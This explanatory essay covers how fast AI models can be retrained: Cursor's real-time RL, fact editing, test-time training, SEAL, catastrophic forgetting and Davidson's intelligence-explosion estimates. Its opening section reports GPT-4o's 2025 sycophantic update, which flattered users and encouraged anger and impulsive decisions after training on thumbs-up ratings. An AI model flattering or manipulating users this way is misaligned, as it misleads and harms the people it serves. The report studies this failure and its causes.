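OpenAI had run into a problem of that kind a year earlier. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to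 several changes that had each looked useful alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update did well in OpenAI's existing tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, so more automatic tests of the same kind would not have caught the problem. Users who tried the update in an A/B test also liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company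 wanted.

Before a major release, OpenAI runs automatic tests, safety evaluations and an A/B test, has expert testers use the model in long sessions, and has people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave. It does not say how long this takes. Before the withdrawal, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks, including training time. Cursor has to fit its tests into five hours, so they must be mostly automatic. OpenAI responded to its mistake by slowing its process, with plans for an extra trial period with volunteers and a rule that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release.

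Cursor's approach is less reckless than this comparison may suggest, because each five-hour update presumably changes the model much less than an OpenAI release does, and a coding assistant has fewer opportunities to do emotional harm. But small declines can add up unnoticed. If each version were half a per cent worse than the last at some task, the developer might dismiss the difference as noise, yet after a week of five-hour cycles the model would be about 15 per cent worse. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each version with a much older one, as long as it tests whatever is getting worse. In the three days OpenAI needed to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, a company on Cursor's schedule could have released 14 more versions, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

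Undoing an update can also take longer than loading the weights. Servers can load new weights in seconds, but OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

### From new weights to a better model

You can tell very little about how fast a model improves from the time per training step. *KernelZero* (2026) describes RL for two small models, one that proposes programming tasks and one that writes code for GPUs. On 8 to 12 A100s, an update took about 9 minutes for one model and 14 for the other. Composer 2, which has a trillion weights, took about as long per step on far more chips.

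The time between deployed versions is a better guide, but it still doesn't measure how long a material improvement takes. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6 five weeks later, according to SiliconANGLE.

| What happens | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One training step | KernelZero | 9–14 minutes |
| | Composer 2 | 5–15 minutes |
| New weights for users | Cursor Tab | 1.5–2 hours |
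| | Composer | as little as 5 hours |
| A new named version or major update | Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | 5 weeks |
| | Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 | about 2 months |
| | GPT-4o, 2024–25 | about 10 weeks on average |

The time between releases only roughly shows how long a material gain takes, because companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons and a new version number doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Still, Composer's largest published gain came with a named release. On CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor achieved the last rise with a new round of continued pretraining and RL, not by accumulating five-hour updates to Composer 1.5.

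Real-time RL could not have replaced that work. Cassano pointed out that people have to use a model before they can react to it, so it must already be good. Dzhulgakov called the method a cherry on top. Composer learns to reason and use tools in simulated tasks, where a bad attempt wastes some computing time but doesn't spoil anyone's work.

A large gain can also require far more rollouts than one update does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve RL jobs that together ran more than 80 million rollouts, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. At their largest, the jobs had 8,576 GPUs for generating rollouts and 1,920 for training. A developer also needs harder tasks as its model improves. Composer came to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks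 for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

Cognition's results show that a new version can easily make RL look faster than it is. On FrontierCode, the company's own test of software engineering, SWE-1.6 scored 9.4 per cent and SWE-1.7 scored 42.3. But Cognition built SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7, whose coding version already scored 30.1, so Cognition's own training added about 12 points. That is still a substantial gain for a model that Moonshot had already given a lot of RL, and Pan and colleagues see it as evidence against a low ceiling on what post-training can add.

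Some gains take much less than a month. R1's training took 80 hours, and LMSYS (2026) reports that 12 hours of RL with LoRA raised the score of the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 on the 2024 AIME maths competition from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent. But the starting score is surprisingly low for such a large model, so the model may mostly have learned to finish its answers within a length limit or to present them correctly. LMSYS ran this test to demonstrate its training software, and one maths score does not show that the model improved at anything else.

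The time between useful updates may even grow as models become more capable. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision, with users returning only every few hours to judge the result. These judgements should be more informative because they concern finished work, but they will arrive later. Cassano likewise expects Cursor to lengthen its cycle again after shortening it. The delay could be much longer for an AI that does research. If its task is to run a three-day experiment, nobody can score the outcome after five hours, even if new weights could reach every server in seconds.

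## Can weights be usefully changed within seconds or minutes?

Cursor's five-hour cycle is slow mainly because users take time to react. An update that doesn't depend on users can be much faster, since a few training steps on a small model take only seconds. Such updates can correct a fact or prepare a model for a single task, but training on very little text can also damage what the model learned earlier.

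### Editing a single fact

Nobody can rewrite a model's memory algorithm by hand, but researchers can change some individual facts. ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats one of the model's matrices as a lookup table. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", the matrix *W* receives a list of numbers *k* that represents the tower, and its output *Wk* carries facts about it. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the editing program first searches for an output *v* that would lead to the answer "Rome". It then changes *W* so that *k* produces *v*. The simplest such change is

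*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. For any other input *j*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*)(*k*ᵀ*j*) ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*), which is zero only if *j* and *k* are orthogonal. ROME's full formula reduces these side effects but does not remove them. The whole edit usually takes seconds. MEMIT, a 2023 method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one batch.

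The side effects add up when edits follow one another. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which this goes wrong. New edits can overwrite earlier ones, or the accumulated changes can move the model so far from its original state that it stops working. *MEMOIR* (2025) compared several editing methods on a Llama 3 model, with 1.00 as a perfect score:

| Method | Edited facts, after 7,000 edits | Same facts, reworded questions | Unrelated answers unchanged | Average after 15,000 edits |
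|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the original weights, and both made the model unusable. The other three methods store edits in an added memory. One of them, GRACE, recalled every fact but often failed when the question was reworded. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) also used an added memory and kept overall performance above 0.93 through 50,000 edits.

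Methods that change the original weights have also improved. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports 10,000 successive edits to models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Its method penalizes moving too far from the original weights, and the computation needed for each edit does not grow with the number of earlier edits.

Even a perfect editing method would do little for AI self-improvement, because someone must already know the right answer before making an edit. It could replace an outdated fact, but it could not make a model better at designing experiments.

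### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training briefly trains a model on a task just before it answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied it to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The method makes training examples by hiding each pair in turn, for the model to predict from the others. Rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids gives up to 250 examples. For each puzzle, the method trains a new LoRA adapter on these examples and uses it to answer.

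On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 5 to 29 per cent. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the model scored 50.5 per cent with ten examples in the prompt, and training on those examples raised the score to 57.8 per cent.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) timed a similar method in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. Making 64 updates to a model with 8 billion weights took 51 seconds per puzzle on a single gaming GPU, which cost about half a cent at the rental price they assumed. This step alone raised accuracy from 18.3 to 44.5 per cent. The model had already been fine-tuned on similar puzzles for 98 GPU-hours.

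The model starts each puzzle from the same weights, so these gains don't accumulate. When Akyürek's team trained one shared adapter on all the ARC tasks, it solved about a quarter fewer of them than separate adapters did, although sharing helped on BIG-Bench Hard. A model can also do well on ARC without changing its weights. Franzen and colleagues cite a score of 82.8 per cent for OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length at a cost of $17 per puzzle. Their own full method reached 71.6 per cent at about 2 cents per puzzle.

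Weights can change even faster, while the model is still reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the basic idea with a model that makes a pretraining-style update after each token it reads:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η*∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁).

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the error on token *t*, ∇*ℓ*ₜ is its gradient and *η* is the learning rate. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) updates only one matrix in each of the model's large non-attention blocks. This method improved a 4-billion-weight model's results on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

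According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the reported gains of both methods came after tens of billions of tokens of training that teaches the model to use its own updates. Training a model of this size on 20 billion tokens would take about 390 GPU-hours at the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. That is little compute, but the instant updates still depend on this slower training run. These updates also serve mainly as a memory for one long text.

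### One problem, 25,600 attempts

A slower form of test-time training has produced new scientific results. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) used RL to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single problem. The model made 512 attempts in each of 50 steps, often starting from one of its better earlier solutions, and each step updated a LoRA adapter.

Ordinary RL would raise the average score, but a scientist needs only one excellent solution. The team therefore maximised

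*J* = log E[e^(*βR*)],

where *R* is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts and *β* controls how much the best ones count. With *β* = 2, attempts that score 1, 1, 1 and 5 give *J* ≈ 8.6, while four attempts that each score 3 give only 6, despite their higher average.

The trained model wrote a GPU program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. It also improved a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380927, the best human result, to 0.380876. That improvement was 17 times as large as the one made by an earlier AI system that searched with fixed weights and reached 0.380924, although the two systems used different models.

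A run cost about $500 on Tinker. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 26,000 tokens takes nearly nine minutes, so 50 steps would take about seven hours. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the cost by training only a small model, which generates strategies for a larger one.

The trained weights are useful for one problem, but the solution remains useful after the developer deletes them. If the solution is a faster GPU program for AI training, the run has helped improve AI without producing a generally better model.

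### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. SEAL has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. For a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of building, the list might include that work began around 1924. The program trains a LoRA adapter on the self-edit and then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. Writing, training and testing take 30–45 seconds in all.

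The outer loop uses RL to teach the model to write better notes, or self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the program tries each one three times, for 750 trials. The program keeps the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tunes the model to write more like those. One round took about six hours on two H100s, which costs roughly $24 at $2 per GPU-hour.

After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows on questions about passages it could no longer see:

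| Training text | Trained on one passage | Trained on 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. With one passage, about half of SEAL's gain came simply from having the model write notes, and the other half came from the outer loop, which made the model better at writing notes it could learn from. This is a small working example of the feedback loop in arguments about self-improvement. But further rounds brought diminishing returns, and the outer loop needs questions with known answers for every passage.

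Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on ARC, where a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings and ways of transforming the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before RL. The 72.5 per cent figure comes from 40 attempts at eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

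In a third experiment, the model learned eight passages one after another. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones, though it did not collapse.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model. That would come close to Yudkowsky's seed AI. In practice, SEAL and this later study let the model choose only training data and settings, and a fixed program does the rest.

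### Why fast updates cause forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured it by teaching a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts in sequence. Each update used many paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the model on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the training. Its score fell by:

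- 89 per cent with full fine-tuning
- 71 per cent with LoRA
- 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, the method they proposed.

A model stores many facts in the same weights, and training it on one fact does nothing to preserve the others. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, but they need to repeat more old data as the model learns more. Fast updates are especially risky because they typically use little data on a narrow subject.

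Sparse memory fine-tuning limits the damage by changing very few weights. One layer of the model looks up information in a million memory slots. Each update trains only the 500 slots that the model uses heavily for the new fact but seldom for ordinary text. The method requires a model with such a layer. Lin and colleagues included theirs from the start of pretraining, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding one to an existing model.

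The training method also affects how much of its earlier ability a model keeps. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science or using software tools. RL and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but RL preserved much more of what the model could do before.

A toy experiment illustrates their explanation. A small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate an arbitrary choice of answers, while RL rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. Forgetting depended closely on how far training moved the network's answer probabilities from their original values. The same relationship held for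 language models, though less closely.

When the team chose supervised answers as close as possible to what the original model was already likely to produce, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, which other methods can also do.

However, training that keeps a model close to its original state may take longer. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a model's internal structure than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly.

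### Learning one thing after another

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that keeps a model close to its original version without needing scores. The model first attempts a task. A second copy, which can see an example answer, calculates its own probabilities for each token of that attempt, and training moves the first copy towards them. Because the training text comes from the model itself, the updates change it less than ordinary supervised fine-tuning does.

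One model learned three skills in sequence this way and kept the earlier ones. In another test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining:

| Method | Direct questions answered fully correctly | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
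| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and did not eliminate forgetting. It worked better with larger models, but worked poorly for turning a model that answered directly into one that reasoned step by step. So far, then, it is better at adding facts and narrow skills than at producing the kind of change that DeepSeek made with R1.

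A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a chat. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this stops hostile users from training it to be racist. The LessWrong post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that models that keep learning may be closer than people expect, and warns that some safety research assumes fixed weights. Cursor's updates to Composer are already a limited example of continual learning.

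### Improving a model without changing its weights

A new prompt takes effect with the next reply, and it can work as well as training. In the test on natural disasters, a model with the right article in its prompt did slightly better than the best-trained model and forgot nothing. This was an ideal case, because the experimenters always supplied the correct article. A real system has to find the article itself, because the full collection was too long for the prompt.

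The gap between Kimi K2.5's scores on the same coding test in Cursor's and Moonshot's setups suggests that better tools and instructions can also matter a great deal.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of improving a model. Six train its weights, and the other two, GEPA and ACE, change only text, so an AI can use them without a training run. GEPA has a model examine its mistakes and rewrite its instructions, and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a playbook of advice by adding or removing entries.

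ACE's playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step tasks in an email program from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. If similar notes helped an AI run experiments with fewer mistakes, the AI would improve materially without new weights, and the first claim of the training-time premise would be false. But the gain shrank on longer tasks, and at ten steps success was close to zero with or without the playbook.

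Training made a larger difference to a weaker model. Before training, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model failed every task with more than one step. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40 per cent of the three-step tasks and 6.7 per cent of the ten-step ones. The study did not test this model with a playbook, so it does not show whether a playbook would have helped.

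Rewriting a prompt with GEPA improved results on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after GEPA rewrote the same prompt for biology. This is less serious than forgetting in weights, because a developer can save the finance prompt separately and reload it when needed.

Prompts that fit past examples too closely are harder to fix. When the task was to predict share prices from company reports, GEPA added general advice about financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. ACE did better on past years but also failed on later ones. Self-distillation improved predictions for later years, although the signal in such reports is weak.

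No method did best everywhere. When facts on Wikipedia changed, GEPA learned the new ones better than any other method, but its score on unchanged facts (out of 1) fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With a modified form of self-distillation, that score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. RL learned the new facts less well than GEPA but kept the unchanged ones more reliably. All these comparisons used one 8-billion-weight model with its reasoning mode off. A stronger model might write better notes and use them better.

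Notes also seem to help least when a task is unlike anything the model has seen. In SEAL's puzzle test, the small Llama model solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its prompt, but it could solve all of them after brief training with the right settings.

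## Would retraining time slow AI systems that improve AI?

None of the updates that take seconds or minutes made an AI much better at research in general, so a long series of large improvements might still need one full training run after another. In a March 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how much retraining would slow AI systems down once they did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. He used a short argument about growth rates and a spreadsheet model, which gave quite different answers.

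### Five doublings become six

Davidson counts progress in doublings of software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define a doubling as an improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would.

Better AI systems do research faster, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects determines *N*, the number of doublings before progress is twice as fast. Davidson's rough estimate is 5. At that rate, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes a month, the sixth takes half a month.

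This leaves out training. Suppose a company needs 18 months for each new generation of model, 15 for research and then 3 for training. (Davidson put the usual gap between leading models at one to two years.) If AI makes the research twice as fast, the cycle falls to 10.5 months, not 9. Even with instant research, each generation would take three months, so progress could never become more than six times as fast. This is the strongest version of the training-time premise, and it is correct if the length of training is fixed.

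Davidson replies that developers can shorten retraining. When researchers double the efficiency of training, a developer can either train for as long as before and get a better model, or train an equally good model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. Out of every six doublings, the developer can use five for better models, which makes research twice as fast, and one for shorter training. The whole cycle then takes half as long. Retraining raises *N* from 5 to 6, but progress still accelerates.

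Because each doubling is shorter than the last, even an endless series of them takes a limited time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If the first doubling takes a month, the whole series takes:

| *N* without retraining | *N* with retraining | Time without | Time with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 months | 9.2 months | 19% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months | 71% |

The second row is Davidson's aggressive case, in which a single doubling of software doubles the pace. Retraining makes that case much less extreme but barely changes his central one. He also assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice the two can overlap, so the real delay could be smaller.

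### Where the estimate of five comes from

Davidson and Houlden's model allows *N* to be calculated from two other quantities:

*N* = 1 ÷ (*p* × (1 − 1/*r*))

- *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.
- *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Davidson and Houlden use 0.3, so twice as many researchers make progress only 23 per cent faster.

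Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. With *r* = 2.5, the formula gives 5.6, which Davidson and Houlden round to 5. But they chose 2.5 as a typical value for cases in which progress accelerates. Their median across all cases is 1.2, which gives an *N* of 20, and retraining would raise that only to 21. Even the values in their ranges that most favor acceleration give 2.3, so the aggressive case with *N* = 1 is outside what they consider.

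They reached the median by adjusting an estimate for image-recognition models:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from the efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The amount of hardware stops growing, so there are no new scales to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
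| Researchers will have found more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustment for fine-tuning and prompting multiplies *r* by about 1.45, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. Davidson and Houlden say these gains may diminish quickly if the base model stays the same. Without the adjustment, the same calculation would give an *r* of about 0.8, and progress would slow down after automation whether or not models needed retraining. They put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent, so the length of training runs matters less to the outcome than *r* does.

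In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also treat the value of *r* as the main question, and they discuss training time as one possible bottleneck.

### Sixteen months instead of five

Davidson's spreadsheet starts just after a developer trains the first AI that can fully automate AI research. The training run took 100 days and used 10^29 FLOP, about 30,000 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. From then on, the developer uses half of its chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI.

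The model measures the AI's training in effective FLOP, which are ordinary FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the start. The training half of the cluster does 5 × 10^26 FLOP a day. At first each one counts once, but after 60 days the algorithms are good enough for each to count four times. The total grows from 1 × 10^29 to:

- 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days
- 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days
- 1.3 × 10^30 after 200 days.

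(The note's text describes the last increase as a hundredfold, but its figures show a thirteenfold increase.) The AI's research productivity rises in proportion to this total. Growth is slow at first because a few weeks of extra training add little to the original 100 days.

In the version without retraining, all the chips do research and every discovery improves the AI immediately. For the main comparison, both versions start at a pace that would double software every 35 days if the AI's research ability stayed the same. That is about ten times as fast as progress in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good:

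| *N* | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With *N* = 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16 months if the first training run took 100 days, and to 10 months if it took 30 days. The cases with a lower *N* also start at a faster pace, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of *N*. Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter, or improvements that don't need retraining turned out to be large.

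### What infinity means in the model

No real AI can become infinitely capable. The result comes from adding up an endless series of ever shorter doublings, and the date is when all of them would be complete. That date is still useful because the early doublings take up most of the time. With *N* = 3 and no retraining, after nine doublings software is about 500 times as good as at the start, progress is eight times as fast, and only an eighth of the total time is left.

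Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has a limit, rather than letting it grow to infinity. They guess that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching that limit, and they make *r* fall steadily to zero along the way. Their model gives about a 60 per cent chance that AI makes more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth.

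They also ran a version in which training must take half as long each time the speed of progress doubles. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without. For at least ten years' progress, the chances were 19 and 17 per cent. Retraining doesn't lower these figures because, when progress slows near the ceiling, developers can let training runs grow longer again, which softens the slowdown. The differences are also small enough to be chance variation between simulations.

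Forethought's later paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions shows why this assumption about shorter runs matters. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time for each round of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose instead that training always takes at least a month, but each generation's capability is the square of the last. At one generation a month, a score of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after four months. The score grows much faster than exponentially but is finite on every date, so a minimum training time would rule out the model's infinite growth without ruling out very fast progress.

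### Why the two methods disagree

Davidson's short argument implies that retraining causes a delay of about 20 per cent, while in his spreadsheet it roughly triples the time. The difference comes mainly from when training runs start to shrink. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over research suddenly, and progress is already ten times as fast even though the latest run still took 100 days. In the short argument, developers have been shortening their runs all along, so a tenfold speed-up would have brought 100 days down to 10. The 30-day results fit this explanation because they are closer to the results without retraining.

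The calculation by Sevilla and colleagues is another reason to expect shorter training runs as progress speeds up, but runs were still getting longer when Epoch AI looked at the trend.

Progress in 2026 looks more like gradual automation than a sudden jump. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Retraining did not prevent this twofold speed-up, but even a fixed three-month run in the example with an 18-month cycle would allow a speed-up of up to six times.

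Developers may also have little time to shorten their training runs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company that trains for three months at a time could complete only a few runs before then, so it would have few chances to make each run shorter than the last.

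### Can training keep getting shorter?

If progress becomes eight times as fast after full automation, Davidson's short argument requires the 100-day run to shrink to about 12 days. Each new run would use an eighth of the compute on the same number of chips. He warns that retraining could delay an explosion much more if developers cannot divide the work among the chips that efficiently.

His starting point, a run of 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, is already close to the known limits. It lies between Epoch AI's lower and higher estimates of where 2024 chips start to lose efficiency. These limits fall when the developer has less time to train. Newer chips with faster connections would raise them, but in a software intelligence explosion the developer is limited to the chips it already has.

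RL may be even harder to shorten than pretraining because its longest rollouts limit how quickly it can finish, especially if the model is learning to run experiments that take days. Better algorithms could still reduce the number of training rounds.

Davidson and Houlden's scenario also has no pauses for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe. If training took 12 days and each model then needed two weeks of safety tests, the tests would take up more of each cycle than the training.

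### Starting again or carrying on

The spreadsheet assumes that a developer can keep training the same AI with each new algorithm, so none of the original training is wasted. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who modelled the limits on parallel training, made a version in which each new model must be trained from scratch. Davidson's note mentions this version but does not give its results.

The spreadsheet's own numbers show roughly what difference it makes. Suppose the developer has algorithms four times as efficient as the original ones and uses half the cluster for 100 days. The new training is worth

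4 × (5 × 10^26) × 100 = 2 × 10^29 effective FLOP.

The total is 3 × 10^29, three times the original, if it continues from the existing AI, but only 2 × 10^29 if it starts again, and it then needs the first 50 days to catch up with the existing AI. Starting from scratch therefore slows progress most early on. Once algorithms are a hundred times as efficient, the same run would amount to 5 × 10^30, and losing the original 10^29 would hardly matter.

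Real developers both train new models and improve existing ones. Better data and better RL methods can usually improve an existing model, which is how Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. A new network design often requires a new model, but DeepSeek gave V3.2 a different form of attention without pretraining a new base model. If most discoveries in an intelligence explosion could be applied to existing models, Davidson's continuous version would be the better guide.

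### Adding post-training

Davidson left post-training out of the spreadsheet's retraining version. The version without retraining suits improvements that take effect at once, such as better prompts. The real answer for *N* = 3 and a 100-day first run should therefore be between 5 and 16 months, depending on how much of the progress comes from improvements like these.

Published post-training runs are considerably shorter than the spreadsheet's, ranging from 80 hours for R1 to three weeks for MiniMax-M1 and Olmo 3.1. If runs like these could supply all the necessary improvements, the explosion would probably take less than the ten months Davidson calculated for a 30-day run. That is a strong assumption, because the gains from RL on one base model seem to be limited, and the largest RL stages now take as much compute as pretraining.

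A mixture seems more likely. While a new base model trains for three months, the developer can keep improving the current one with RL and better tools. Suppose it makes three improvements in that time, each of which makes the AI 10 per cent more productive as a researcher. When the new base model is ready, the old one is about a third more productive and has already found better algorithms with its extra ability. In that case, post-training shortens the intelligence explosion even though it cannot replace the large pretraining runs.

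### An AI that never finishes training

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a company that largely avoids waiting for new models. One of its systems, Agent-2, never really finishes training, because the company updates Agent-2's weights every day using data that the previous day's version helped to produce.

Daily updates do not remove the delay that Davidson measured. His AI also trains continuously, and with *N* = 3 it still takes 16 months, because each day's training is small compared with everything the AI has already learned. Agent-2 could improve faster only if its daily training added much more ability, for example because RL on well-chosen tasks adds more per FLOP than pretraining does. Cursor's five-hour updates show that updating weights often is practical, but the largest published gains for its models came from longer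 runs.

According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027*'s median forecast is that it takes eight months to go from an AI that beats the best human programmers to one that is far better than any human at AI research. They estimate that the same advance would take about six years at recent rates of progress. Their own model gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

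Lifland and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *AI 2027*, have since made their forecasts more aggressive. They give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of their methods extend recent trends in how fast AI improves or how much it helps researchers. Those trends already include the time companies spent on training, so the forecasts assume that training will not become a worse bottleneck than it has been. That assumption is reasonable for the next few doublings of speed but less so for a tenfold acceleration.

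Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds accelerating progress more likely than before, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress to several times its present pace.

### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI self-improvement runs into problems before training begins. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI systems now help build their successors, but expects so much to go wrong in the process that progress will be closer to linear than explosive. He gives three reasons.

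Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test text, while a leading model has to do many things well at once. He says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training is in the last 1–3 per cent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at anything else. His second reason is that each extra agent adds less. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and a researcher who can direct three or four agents may not find useful work for 300. His third reason, which he considers minor, is that people will still decide who gets expensive compute.

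His second point rests on Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. In the 18-month example, training is the part that stays slow. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related argument that methods for coordinating researchers have usually improved fast enough, but may not keep up if the number of AI researchers grows extremely quickly.

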